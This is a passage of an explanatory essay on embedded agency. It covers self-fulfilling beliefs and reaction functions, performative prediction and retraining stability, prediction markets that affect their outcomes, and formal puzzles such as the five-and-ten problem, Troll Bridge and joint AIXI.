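This test can miss a dependence between row and column, because a table allows every combination of the two. Garrabrant and colleagues introduce their tables with Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put money in a closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone and leave a second one behind. The rows are taking one box or both, and the columns are money or no money. The predictor has matched the column to the row, but the table doesn't show this. So even when the rows merge, the solver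 has to check separately whether somebody set the column by modelling her.

Redrawing the line between agent and environment on paper doesn't close a route either. The woman could count her tone of voice as part of the environment, but her partner would still hear it. To close a route, she has to change something in the world, as the poker player does when he plays online. In a Cartesian frame, many such changes are *commitments*, in which an agent deletes some of her rows, which represent her options. Garrabrant and colleagues call the agent with fewer options a subagent of the original one.

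### Four problems put through the check

A sudoku is a Cartesian problem because the printed clues fix the answer and the solver affects the grid only by writing in it. Being certain that a square holds a 7 doesn't put a 7 there. She may waste half an hour on a wrong digit, but writing it was an action she chose.

A forecaster's opinion has no significant effect on tomorrow's rain, even if she reads her forecast on television. But the broadcast does affect how many people go to the beach. A café owner deciding how much ice cream to order faces a different question from the forecaster's, because the forecast itself helps determine the answer.

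**A published election forecast.** As long as the forecaster keeps her forecast private, this is like the weather. Once she publishes it, voters may decide that their side has already won, or that it can't win, and stay at home. If she has promised to publish whatever she believes, the problem belongs with the leaks rather than the Cartesian problems, even though she chose to publish. Her belief then reaches the voters without any further decision on her part.

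Valentine makes a related point about prediction markets, where people bet on an outcome and outsiders read the price as a probability. Traders who want to influence an election can buy to move the price, which then no longer reflects what anyone believes. This can happen even if the tactic doesn't work, as long as the traders think it will. A commenter under Garrabrant's post describes a more extreme case, a game from workshops on reasoning. The instructors told players that the best strategy was always to write down their true probability. A player could make that strategy fail with a market on whether the last bet in that same market would be under 50%.

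The election forecaster can stop her forecast from affecting the vote by sealing it until the polls close. Her problem is then Cartesian, but the forecast is useless to anyone who wanted it before voting.

**A quarrel with a partner.** All four routes apply. She chooses what to say, and her opinion of him leaks into how she says it. The quarrel has made her angry, which affects how she thinks about it. He also has a model of her, built up over years, and may be responding to what he expects her to say before she says it.

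She can stop the leak for a while by going for a walk alone. Her anger may fade on the way, which deals with some of the machinery. Valentine recommends something similar in general terms, disentangling conscious thinking from the social problem so that it can act more like a Cartesian agent. But the walk doesn't change the other person's model of her, and her voice can start the leak again when she gets home.

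She might instead treat the two of them as a single solver and ask what they should do about their quarrel. This is often a good idea, but it doesn't make the problem Cartesian. His expectations of her are still part of the problem, though they now belong to the couple trying to solve it rather than to another agent.

### How much embedding is enough to matter

Taken literally, the check would classify every problem as embedded. A weather forecaster breathes a little faster when she is sure of herself, and her breath moves the air. She can ignore this route because it has no tendency to make her forecast right or wrong. A route matters only if it is strong enough to change the answer. Frames don't measure this, because their tables show whether two rows differ but not how often the difference matters. Garrabrant and colleagues list adding probabilities as future work.

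Many problems are partly embedded. A commenter under Garrabrant's post describes a student who believes that she will get into a university if she works hard enough. The belief may cause her to work, but she may still not be good enough. For facts that a person partly controls, Garrabrant suggests, with a "maybe", breaking them into pieces she controls and pieces she doesn't. Where this works, she can treat each piece differently. For example, the student can measure her current grasp of algebra honestly, whatever she decides to believe about her prospects.

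Whether the solver is part of the problem also depends on exactly what she is asking. The same commenter imagines a man who is wrongly convinced he is a master brain surgeon. His confidence may get him into an operating theatre, since people take confidence as a sign of skill, but it won't save the patient. The question "Will they let me operate?" is therefore embedded, but "Can I do the operation?" mostly isn't. Even a sudoku becomes embedded if the question is whether she can finish it within ten minutes in front of an audience, because believing she is behind can make her fumble.

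Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate a formal counterpart to this with an example about snacks. An agent can ask for chocolate or not, in a place that has either apples or oranges and may or may not have chocolate. If the worlds record which snack she gets, the table needs four columns. If they record only how much she enjoys it, and she likes both fruits equally, two columns are enough because the other two are duplicates. Duplicate rows merge in the same way. The two umbrella rows merged because the worlds recorded only umbrellas and weather. If the worlds also recorded whether she spent the walk worrying about rain, the rows would be distinct again.

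Whether a problem is embedded depends partly on how the solver describes it, because she chooses the question and the level of detail. Once she has chosen them, whether her beliefs make a difference is a matter of fact, and she can be wrong about it.

She can also be wrong because her list is incomplete. *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too* describes a hypothetical computer that learns what its owner wants from what she types, until a cat walks across the keyboard. The post concludes that nothing in the world corresponds exactly to a person's output channel. A commenter disagrees, and thinks people can build such a channel but can't make it safe from tampering. Either way, a verdict of "Cartesian" only means that she hasn't found another route yet, since somebody could steam open even the forecaster's sealed envelope.

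### Difficulties that a Cartesian agent has too

Researchers have also classed some problems as embedded agency problems that don't seem to depend on being inside the world. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* (2018) includes ontological crises in this category, but Alexei could have one while playing a video game from outside it. Suppose he wants to collect as many gold coins as possible, and then learns that the game contains no coins, only numbers in memory that sometimes put yellow discs on the screen. He has to work out what he wants now.

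*Humans Are Embedded Agents Too* also lists logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows, as an embedded problem. Its author recalls switching a political position in about half an hour after hearing a new argument. A commenter replies that logical uncertainty comes from limited computing power, and that an infinite agent could in principle be part of its universe and still see every consequence of its beliefs. That seems right for the purposes of the check. The sudoku solver knows all the clues and rules but not what goes in the middle square, and her ignorance has no effect on what belongs there.

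It still makes sense to group these difficulties together, because anything that sits inside a world larger than itself is bound to run into them. But being confused, or having to rethink one's concepts, belongs on the list of routes only if the rethinking changes the problem. A physicist who gives up the idea of solid matter doesn't change her table, whereas if the woman on her walk gives up the idea that she is the reasonable one, her partner will probably notice a difference in her when she gets home.

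## When belief changes the outcome

The man in Valentine's bar does better if he overrates his chances. *Irrationality is Socially Strategic* takes this as a sign that truth-seeking, which works well on Cartesian problems, is often a terrible approach to embedded ones. Whether truth-seeking is a bad approach to a particular embedded problem depends on how the belief affects the outcome.

Suppose someone believes that an outcome has chance *p*, and the real chance, given that belief, is *f*(*p*), where *f* is called her reaction function. For the forecaster thinking about tomorrow's rain, *f* is constant because her belief doesn't affect the chance of rain. A false belief can therefore only mislead her, which explains why, as Valentine remarks in a comment, truth-seeking never seems to backfire outside embedded problems.

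When *f* isn't flat, a belief is accurate if *f*(*p*) = *p*, meaning it is true once she holds it. Mathematicians call such a self-confirming belief a fixed point. A reaction function can have one fixed point, several or none.

### Five reaction functions

The numbers in these five problems are invented. In each, *p* is the belief that things will go well: the jumper will land, the singer will get the part, the bank will survive, the student will pass, or the road will be clear.

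| Problem | Real chance, given belief *p* | Accurate beliefs | Beliefs that make success likeliest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leap | *p* | all of them | 1 |
| Audition | 0.2 + 0.5*p* | 0.4 | 1 |
| Bank | 0.1 if *p* is below 0.5, otherwise 0.9 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.5 or more |
| Exam | 1 − *p* | 0.5 | 0 |
| Back road | 1 if *p* is 0.5 or less, otherwise 0 | none | 0.5 or less |

The leap is a puzzle that philosophers use in arguments about rational belief. A woman is about to leap across a chasm, and confidence helps her so much that her chance of getting across equals her belief that she will. Whether she puts her chance at 20% or 95%, she is right. Truth and success don't conflict here, since a belief of 100% would be true and would get her across safely. But she can't settle on 100% by studying the chasm, because the evidence fits every belief equally well.

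Scoring accurate beliefs does not always identify a single best one. A common way to score a forecast is to count the outcome as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, then square the difference between that number and the forecast. For the leap, the expected penalty at belief *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at both 0% and 100%. A jumper who is certain that she will fall therefore scores as well as one who is certain that she will land.

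The audition is the problem that best fits Valentine's claim. A singer who believes her chance of getting the part is 0.4 has a real chance of 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, and no other belief is accurate. If she can get herself to believe her chance is 0.9, her real chance rises to 0.65, so the false belief makes her much more likely to get the part.

Her belief also guides her choices, though, and this can hurt her. Suppose the part is worth 1 unit to her and the loss from a failed audition is 1 unit. With a belief of 0.4 she would stay at home, since she would expect to lose on average. With a belief of 0.9 she goes, and gains 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3 units on average, so the false belief helps her. But suppose the loss from failing is 3 units, perhaps because she has to give up her job to attend. She still goes, because she expects to gain 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 units, but on average she actually loses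 0.4 units, since 0.65 − 0.35 × 3 = −0.4. The false belief helps her only while the loss from failing is less than about 1.86 units, but she will keep going to auditions until it reaches 9.

Now suppose she keeps honest records. While she believes her chance of getting a part is 0.9, she gets 65% of the parts, so she revises her belief to 0.65. That lowers her real chance to 0.525, and when she revises her belief to match, her chance falls again, to 0.4625. Her record justifies each revision, but each one makes her less successful. Her belief and her real chance both approach 0.4, and the gap between them halves each time.

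She corrects the false belief in this example each time she checks it, so it persists only if she doesn't check. She has a good reason not to, which she may be hiding even from herself. The reaction function gives her the incentive that Valentine's theory requires, but it doesn't make the belief resist correction.

Depositors can hold either of two accurate beliefs about the bank. If they think it will probably fail, they withdraw their money, and it nearly always fails. If they think it will probably survive, they leave their money in, and it nearly always survives. Depositors who start by giving the bank a 0.3 chance of survival will look at the record, revise to 0.1 and stay there, because banks whose depositors expect failure do fail nine times in ten. Depositors who start at 0.6 will revise to 0.9, which the record supports equally well. The 0.9 belief is both accurate and good for everyone,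 but depositors who believe 0.1 can't reach it by following their evidence.

**The exam** shows that pessimism can be the useful bias. This student studies less the surer she is of passing. If she is convinced that she will fail, she works so hard that she passes. The only accurate belief she can hold is that her chance of passing is 0.5, and she may have trouble finding it. If she starts at 0.9, her actual chance is 0.1. Revising her belief to 0.1 raises her chance to 0.9, and she can swing between the two forever. She would do better to move only halfway towards what her record shows. From 0.9, that takes her to 0.5, where she stays.

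**The back road** has no accurate forecast. Here *p* is the published probability that the road will be clear. If *p* is above 50%, everyone takes the road and fills it. Otherwise, everyone stays away and it is clear. If the forecaster copies the latest result each time, her forecasts run 0, 1, 0, 1, and she is wrong every day.

Her problem is a resisting problem in the full sense, because each correction triggers the response that undoes it. It also fits Valentine's general claim fairly well, because the failed forecasts are a by-product of the drivers' solution to an embedded problem, how to choose a road when everybody else is choosing too. But nobody is protecting the failure or hiding a motive, since the drivers simply want to get home.

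### When a correct public forecast exists

The economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later worked with John von Neumann to found game theory, thought that all economic forecasting had roughly the same problem as the back road. He argued in 1928 that any forecast published with enough authority would change what people did, and so make itself wrong. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the mathematics of such forecasts, describes the answer that came in the 1950s.

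In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) distinguished private predictions, which can't affect events, from public ones, which can. They asked when a public prediction will still come true after people have reacted to it. In a paper published the same year, Herbert Simon asked the same question about election forecasts. He considered voters who join the side that a poll shows ahead (the bandwagon effect) or rally to the side that is behind (the underdog effect). All three concluded that a correct public forecast exists as long as the outcome stays within fixed limits and people's reaction varies continuously with the forecast, without jumps.

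The simplest case of the proof can be drawn in a square, with the forecast running from 0 to 1 along the bottom and the outcome from 0 to 1 up the side. Forecast and outcome are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. A reaction function is a line from the left edge to the right edge. The line can't start below the diagonal or end above it, so if it has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. In symbols, *f*(0) − 0 is at least 0 and *f*(1) − 1 is at most 0, so a continuous *f*(*p*) − *p* must be 0 somewhere. For forecasts of many quantities at once, the same idea requires a harder result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

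The proof doesn't apply to the back road because the road's line jumps over the diagonal. The bank's line also jumps, but two beliefs about the bank are still accurate, so a correct forecast can exist without continuity, even though continuity guarantees one.

Jumps are common wherever somebody acts on a cutoff. Suppose a school gives extra help to any pupil whose forecast chance of graduating is 80% or less. One pupil has a 70% chance without help and a 90% chance with it. If the school's forecast for her is 70%, she gets help and her chance is 90%. If the forecast is 90%, she gets no help and her chance is 70%. No forecast for this pupil is accurate. The pupil is invented, but *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence from public schools in Wisconsin that the likelihood of graduating does jump at such a cutoff. The school's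 system is meant to make its own low forecasts wrong, so it would be odd to call it a failure.

Even where a correct forecast exists, the forecaster has to find it. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the major difficulties of predicting social events are those of private prediction, which suggests that making the forecast public adds little difficulty. But Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that their forecaster has to know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe her. If the audition function described a public forecast and people suddenly took it half as seriously, the 0.5 in the formula would become 0.25, and the correct forecast would drop from 40% to about 27%. A forecaster who didn't know she had lost credibility would keep publishing 40%.

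Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a general model of exchange under uncertainty and found that even an otherwise well-behaved economy may have no statistically correct public prediction, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

In his own model, Palacio-Vera divides people into "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, and drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits. People revise their expectations each time they guess wrong about the crowd.

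With enough hermits, the model settles at a stable point, because whenever too many people crowd onto one choice, some leave it. A forecaster who can predict that point in private can also publish it safely, without knowing how much people believe her. This makes real traffic easier to forecast publicly than the back road in the table, where every driver switched at the same number.

When everyone is a tracker, the outcome depends on what people happen to expect, so a private forecaster may have no reliable basis for a prediction. But if people fully believe a public forecaster, she can announce a bank run and be right. Her main obstacle is credibility. The most uncomfortable result in the model seems to be that a forecaster can have a perfect public record without understanding anything about banks.

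### When retraining settles

An existence proof doesn't show what will happen if a forecaster keeps publishing, checking the results and updating. In 2020, the computer scientist Juan Carlos Perdomo and three colleagues took up that question with their theory of performative prediction, in which a predictive model changes the data its makers later collect. For example, if a video platform predicts that you will like a clip, it shows you the clip prominently, which makes you more likely to watch it. The economists of the 1950s had studied a single forecast for a whole economy or election, but in this theory a prediction about one person can affect what that person does.

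The theory treats updating as a loop in which one deploys a model, collects the resulting data, chooses the model that best fits those data, and repeats. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the main theorem, which uses three quantities.

- ε (epsilon) measures how far the data move when the model changes by one unit.
- β (beta) measures how strongly a change in the data changes the direction in which the fitting procedure wants to move the model.
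- γ (gamma) measures how sharply the penalty rises on either side of the best model, and so how firmly the data pin that model down.

If εβ/γ is less than 1, retraining settles on a single stable model from any starting point. After *k* rounds, the current model's distance from the stable one is at most (εβ/γ)^*k* times the starting distance.

The singer was doing this with her records. When someone forecasts a single chance and scores it by squared error, β/γ is 1, so the ratio is the absolute value of the reaction function's slope. Her slope was 0.5, so her error halved at each revision. She needs four revisions to remove nine-tenths of the error, and with a slope of 0.9 she would need 22. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) describes the same slowdown as the feedback strength approaches 1. In the exam problem the slope is −1, so the ratio is 1 and the student's beliefs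 swing back and forth without settling.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a later survey, stresses that retraining is not guaranteed to settle if any of the theorem's assumptions fails. It may still settle, as the bank's depositors do after a single revision. Even when the assumptions hold, retraining reaches the stable point only in the infinite limit, so in practice people stop when the updates become small enough.

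The same mathematics applies to models that learn from their own output. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) notes that repeatedly training a model on generated text can narrow its range or degrade it in other ways, which has led to worries about "model collapse".

### Stable is not the same as best

A model is stable if it is the best fit to the data that it brings about. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because nothing you hear there challenges what you believe. Another model may still have a lower penalty once it is deployed and the world reacts to it. They call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest penalty after that reaction.

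With the audition function, the stable forecast is not the one with the lowest expected penalty. Suppose a critic publishes the singer's chances and she believes whatever he publishes. The stable forecast is 0.4, and its expected penalty is 0.24. If he publishes 0 instead, her real chance drops to 0.2, and his expected penalty drops to 0.2. In general, publishing *p* gives him an expected penalty of 0.2 + 0.1*p*, so he does best with the lowest possible forecast. A lower forecast improves his score because it discourages her, which makes her result more predictable.

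He couldn't discover this from the data he had. While he publishes 0.4, she gets 40% of the parts, so a forecast of 0 would have a penalty of 0.4 on that record, much worse than his 0.24. A forecast of 0 does better only once he publishes it and her confidence drops. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which means fitting the world as it is now, from steering, which means pushing the world to where the predictions do better, and a critic who is paid for his score has a reason to steer.

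So for one simple reaction function, people with different goals would choose different beliefs. Someone who wants to be accurate picks 0.4, someone who wants the part picks 1, and someone who wants the best score picks 0. "Truth-seeking" could describe wanting to be accurate or wanting the best score, and Valentine's argument is clearly about wanting to be accurate.

Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster who may randomise can always find forecasts that pass rigorous tests of calibration. Calibration means roughly that events forecast at 70% happen 70% of the time. The result holds however people react to the forecasts, even if a small change in the forecast causes a sudden change in behaviour. In his example, the real chance of an event is 0.01 higher than the forecast when the forecast is 0.5 or below, and 0.01 lower when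 it is above 0.5, so no single forecast is accurate. But if the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 0.5 and a number just above it, the errors cancel on average.

Her forecasts are also useless. They are always about 50%, and their expected squared error is about 0.25, the highest possible in this example. If she had announced 0%, the real chance would have been 1% and her expected squared error 0.01. Perdomo takes this as a reason to doubt that matching outcomes was ever a sufficient goal for social forecasts.

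Farina and Perdomo prove a similar result for retraining. They consider "no-regret" updating methods, which over time do about as well, on average, as the best fixed forecast would have done on the same record. If a forecaster picks at random from all the forecasts such a method has produced, the mixture is stable however people respond.

On the back road, copying the latest result gave 0, 1, 0, 1. Suppose the forecaster instead publishes the average of all results so far. Starting from 0, her forecasts run 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.57 and so on. They approach 50%, and the road is clear every second day. Her forecasts swing much less than before and are about right on average. But anyone who knew the rule and kept quiet could predict with certainty every morning whether the road would be clear, so her forecast is uncertain only because she publishes it.

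### The man at the bar

Whether confidence helps the man in Valentine's bar example depends on the slope, which nobody in the discussion under the post measured. Confidence might help him up to a point, as it does the singer. Or he might be so sure of a welcome that he makes no effort, like the student.

A commenter objects that even if confidence helps, the man at the bar doesn't need the false belief, and that truth-seeking works badly for him only because he does it badly. In the commenter's experience, the men who are most successful with women aren't worried about not being liked, but they don't project certainty that they will be. They can accept that a woman really might not like them, and he thinks that engaging openly with that possibility is often what makes them attractive.

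The woman responds to his manner, and his estimate matters only because it affects his manner. If he can be relaxed while believing his chance is 0.4, his belief no longer changes the chance, and the reaction function is flat. He then has both the better odds and an accurate estimate of them.

For a while, another commenter wrote down how likely each message he sent on a dating site was to get a reply. Most got none, but he doesn't think the practice made him less confident. He argues that a man who knows he has a 5% chance loses nothing when he is turned down, because he expected it. If he has no idea of his chances, he can take each rejection as evidence that he is a failure and become anxious. A 5% chance can also be worth taking, since twenty such messages have about a 64% chance of getting at least one reply if the replies are independent.

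This is one man's report about himself, and the setting suits him because a woman reading a message can't see the sender's face, so she has fewer ways to pick up on his estimate than she would in a bar. But it does show that a person can feel confident and keep honest odds at the same time, and the objection depends on that being possible.

Valentine replies that the man could rearrange things in this way, and that learning to do so is probably an important part of becoming more rational. But he hasn't yet, and the trouble comes from his being embedded. If he frets about his own worry, the fretting can put her off, which is what he was worried about. Telling him to stop worrying doesn't solve this.

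The arithmetic also leaves out the distortion that Valentine expects in anyone who reasons about such a problem from inside it. The singer corrected her false belief because she kept honest records. A man who counts every polite excuse as a near miss will have records that seem to confirm his belief, and he can stay at 0.9 indefinitely. His belief resists correction because of how he reads the evidence, not because of the reaction function.

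The first commenter responds by asking which of the man's models is distorted. He imagines someone who decides that women will like him because he was born on a prime-numbered day, which is interesting, and women like interesting men. The theory is nonsense, but if it stops him signalling "don't like me", his behaviour fits the situation better than before. The commenter compares him to a thermostat, which works as long as its switching suits the room, whatever anybody believes about why. Only the man's explanation of his success is false, and he could drop it if he found a direct way to behave well.

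That seems right about the remedy, but a false explanation can do harm while it lasts, because it will also guide what the man does next. If he thinks his birthday makes him irresistible, he may not take no for an answer, and then the bias that is useful to him harms her.

Valentine and the commenter conclude that they may not disagree about anything substantial. The commenter suggests amending the post's title to "Irrationality is socially strategic (if you're irrational)", which makes the claim much easier to defend. If someone's manner follows his estimate of his chances, an honest estimate is a handicap when optimism would improve those chances and failure would do little harm, as may be the case for many people in bars.

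### Markets that affect what they predict

Valentine's other example is the prediction market, which, according to the post, can be reliable only if its state doesn't interact with what it predicts. This condition can fail in several ways, with different consequences.

In the mildest case, somebody pushes the price but the price doesn't affect the event. Take a contract that pays $1 if a candidate wins, and suppose her real chance is 40%. A supporter who wants her to look strong buys until the price reaches 60 cents. Anyone who sells to him at that price gets 60 cents for a contract worth 40 cents on average, so traders can profit at his expense by correcting the price. The price can stay wrong while his money lasts, or if other traders don't know her chances well enough to bet against him. But her chance is still 40%, and in principle someone outside the market could work it out.

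If voters do react to the price, and the audition function describes how, a price of 90 cents raises her real chance to 65%. The supporter's buying has improved her chance, but sellers still gain 25 cents a contract on average, so the price will tend to fall. The only price that no one has a reason to correct is 40 cents. That price is accurate even though the market is influencing the election, so Valentine's condition is too strict. Traders can allow for their own influence if they know the reaction function, just as Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster could.

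If voters behave like the bank's depositors, the supporter needs to do much less. He pushes the price from 10 cents to just over 50. The candidate's real chance of winning then jumps to 90%, so other traders buy the contract for profit until it reaches 90 cents. He can stop spending, because the price is now correct. Valentine's warning applies fully to this market. Even if the price is perfectly accurate, an outsider may learn nothing from it about how the election would have gone without the market.

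Researchers still disagree about how strong the bandwagon and underdog effects are, so it is hard to say how close real elections come to any of these. For an election to come close, the effects would have to be strong among people who look at the market, or at news reports about it, before they vote.

Finally, a bet can give a trader a reason to change the outcome himself, even if nobody else sees the price. Suppose a market puts the chance that a company's chief executive will say "dragonfly" in a speech at 10%. If the executive could buy 10,000 contracts at 10 cents each, he would pay $1,000, say the word and collect $10,000. His buying would raise the price and reduce his profit, but the incentive is greatest when the market is most confident that the event won't happen. Elections are fairly safe from this because hardly any trader can decide one alone, but questions about what one person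 will say or do are vulnerable, especially if that person is allowed to bet.

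## When an agent reasons about a world that contains it

The executive who can bet on his own speech can still easily compare his options, because he can imagine both saying "dragonfly" and leaving it out. An agent that knows enough about itself can lose this ability and then fail at a very easy problem, even though nobody reacts to its beliefs or gains from its mistake.

### Five dollars or ten

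In the five-and-ten problem, an agent may take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant write this out as two short computer programs, one for the agent and one for the universe, each of which can refer to the other's code. The universe pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent spends some time looking for proofs of sentences of this form:

> If I take the five I get *x* dollars, and if I take the ten I get *y* dollars.

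Here *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10. If the agent finds a proof of such a sentence with *x* larger than *y*, it takes the five. If it runs out of time first, it takes the ten. An agent that searches for long enough always finds such a proof and takes the five, even though the five isn't better.

To see why, one needs two facts about logic. In formal logic, an "if" sentence counts as true whenever its first part is false, so "if I am in Paris, I am on the Moon" is true of everyone who isn't in Paris. The other fact is Löb's theorem, from 1955: if you can prove that a proof of some sentence *P* would make *P* true, then you can prove *P*. In symbols, with □ for "it is provable that":

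$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P$$

Let *P* be the sentence "If I take the five, I get 5 dollars, and if I take the ten, I get 0 dollars."

1. Suppose a proof of *P* exists.
2. The agent eventually finds it. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent takes the five.
3. The universe pays 5 dollars, so the first half of *P* is true.
4. The agent doesn't take the ten, so the second half of *P* is also true, because its "if" part is false.
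5. A proof of *P* would therefore make *P* true. The agent can work this out for itself, since it has both programs.
6. By Löb's theorem, *P* is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

No step contains an error, and *P* is true. The agent doesn't take the ten, so every sentence that begins "if I take the ten" is true, including "if I take the ten, I get ten dollars". The agent can also prove that sentence from the universe's code, but its rule makes it act on any proof that favours the five. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of *P* spurious because the ten looks worthless only because the agent doesn't take it.

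Checking the reasoning more carefully doesn't help, because it contains no mistake. More computing time makes the outcome worse, because an agent with little time finds no proof and takes the ten by default, while one with plenty of time finds the proof and takes the five. The second agent can't learn from experience either, since it never takes the ten and so never sees the result.

The trouble extends beyond idealised reasoners with unlimited time. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for systems with limited memory and processing speed. The theorem isn't always bad news, since such agents can cooperate by writing proofs about one another.

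An agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs faces a different problem. To estimate how likely a payoff is if it takes the ten, it divides the probability that it takes the ten and gets that payoff by the probability that it takes the ten. If it is already certain that it will take the five, both probabilities are zero, and zero divided by zero is undefined.

### Keeping the agent unsure of itself

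The agent above follows a lopsided rule, taking the five if it finds a proof and the ten if it doesn't. A fairer agent would look for any proof of what each action yields, starting with the shortest, and then take the better action. This agent takes the ten, because the genuine proof is very short. But if somebody rewrites the universe's program so that it behaves the same way but is much harder to predict, the genuine proof becomes long. The spurious proof hardly grows, because it doesn't depend on working out what the universe does, so the agent finds it first.

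Another common suggestion is that a real agent is never completely certain, because even if it knows its program perfectly, it can't be sure about its hardware. Demski and Garrabrant reply that an agent which is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can go through the same proof within that 95%. A little doubt also makes the division possible, but it doesn't make the answer sensible. In one of their examples, an agent nearly always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and many other things would go wrong. So it expects the right path to be terrible and goes left, although it has learned nothing about the right path itself.

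The agent could instead use *epsilon-exploration*, taking each action with some small probability and learning its consequences over many similar games. It must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those occasions as special and learn nothing from them about ordinary ones. This works in many cases, but it fails when taking an action once at random has different consequences from taking it as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a job as a security guard whose interviewer can read her source code. A single random theft might do her no harm, since the interviewer can't predict it and may see no point in punishing a one-off act. If she concludes from this that stealing is worthwhile and makes it her policy, the interviewer will see the policy and not hire her.

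An outsider can see that the agent in the five-and-ten problem should take the $10, because the outsider has already divided the world into the agent and everything else, and can imagine a different agent in its place. The agent has no such view of itself. Neither do people, yet they still take the $10. Asked what would happen if they took the $5, they may even give an absurd answer, such as that they would have to be blind, but this does no harm because they are rejecting the worse option. The formal agent makes an equally absurd prediction about the better option. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that human decision-making does something here that nobody yet understands.

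### Troll Bridge

The *chicken rule* is a blunter way to stop an agent from knowing its own choice too early. As soon as the agent is certain that it won't take an action, it takes that action. An agent with consistent logic can therefore never prove in advance that it will turn an option down, which blocks the spurious proof about the ten.

In a puzzle called Troll Bridge, the chicken rule works against the agent. The agent gets 10 points for crossing a bridge safely and 0 for staying where it is. A troll under the bridge will blow it up if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, and the agent then loses 10 points. The dumb reason here is the chicken rule, which makes the agent cross if it is certain that it won't. When the rule doesn't apply, the agent picks the action with the higher expected score, and it stays if the two are tied.

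Suppose the agent has a proof that crossing will lose it 10 points, but it crosses anyway. It can't have crossed for the payoff, since it expected −10 from crossing and 0 from staying. It must have crossed because of the chicken rule, so the troll blows up the bridge. So if there is a proof that crossing loses 10 points, then crossing does lose 10 points. By Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and once the agent finds it, it stays on its side.

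The agent refuses to cross because it is certain of the explosion, not because it is cautious. It would refuse even if the explosion took away only a millionth of a point. One kind of learning agent may cross safely for a long time, earning 10 points on each trip, then stop when it discovers the proof.

The agent's fear at the bridge is self-confirming, like the jumper's at the chasm. But the agent isn't free to pick a better belief, as the jumper was, because it has a valid argument for the bad one.

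The agent here can take risks, so it ought to be able to decide that its logic is very probably sound and that 10 points are worth the risk of crossing the bridge. Refusing seems fair for an agent that never takes risks. If it acts only on proofs, it can't prove that its own logic is consistent, so perhaps it shouldn't cross a bridge whose safety depends on that. But an agent that can take risks and still refuses is like a chess player who sees a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves and rejects it, reasoning that only poor players put their queen in danger and that a poor player would bungle the next three moves. She treats the move as evidence about herself before looking at what it does on the board.

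The five-and-ten problem is a better example of an agent defeating itself unaided, because the troll is contrived and acts somewhat like an opponent. Troll Bridge matters because it shows how the chicken rule can fail. An agent with the rule can reason itself out of crossing, but dropping the rule would leave it open to spurious proofs again, which are much more common. A proper repair would probably require solving the open problem of how an agent should reason about an option it can prove it won't take.

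### An AIXI that predicts its own actions

AIXI, the ideal agent that weighs every program its environment might be, avoids these puzzles because it treats its own actions as inputs from outside. Wyeth and Hutter examine what happens when AIXI also predicts its own actions. They put its actions and percepts (observation-reward pairs) into one sequence and use a single universal distribution to predict all of it. They call the result joint AIXI. It is the most direct way to turn AIXI into an embedded agent, and researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that it would fail.

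The change makes the agent's own actions count as evidence about the world. Suppose two programs of equal length have predicted every percept correctly so far, but only one of them also predicted the agent's actions. AIXI gives them equal weight because it judges programs only on how well they predict percepts. Joint AIXI gives more weight to the one that also predicted the actions.

Wyeth and Hutter test it on one of the simplest possible environments. The agent sends a 0 or a 1, and the environment returns the same digit as the reward. The history is therefore a series of pairs, such as 00 11 00 00 11, in which the agent chooses the first digit and the environment copies it.

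Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had already studied sequences like this in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011). They remark that any child would quickly learn to predict the copies, but prove that the universal distribution sometimes doesn't. For some choices of the first digits, the probability it assigns to the copied digit keeps dropping below a fixed level short of 100%, however much of the sequence it has been given. Wyeth and Hutter extend the result to joint AIXI. For some sequence of actions, the probability joint AIXI assigns to the whole run of correct rewards shrinks towards zero. Under AIXI's own distribution, that probability stays above a fixed positive number, because one of its hypotheses is "the environment copies my action", which always predicts the reward correctly.

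The condition is that an adversary picks the actions to spoil the learning. No computer program could produce such a sequence of actions, but joint AIXI can't be computed either. This means that none of the programs it considers correctly describes how it chooses, and the usual guarantees about learning don't apply. Without those guarantees, it is hard to prove anything useful about the actions, so Wyeth and Hutter assume the worst case.

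The missing confidence goes to the possibility that the sequence ends. The universal distribution comes from running programs, and some programs print a few digits and then stop printing, so the distribution reserves some probability for there being no next digit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it gives 60% to the right digit, 1% to the wrong one and 39% to no digit. *Normalization* repairs this by removing the last possibility and rescaling the other two, so the right digit gets 0.60/0.61, or about 98%. Lattimore and colleagues proved that after normalization the predictor learns the copies, and every other pattern in which a computable rule fixes certain digits from the ones before. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that a normalized joint AIXI will learn to predict any deterministic environment, meaning one in which the history so far determines the next percept, even if an adversary picks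 the agent's actions.

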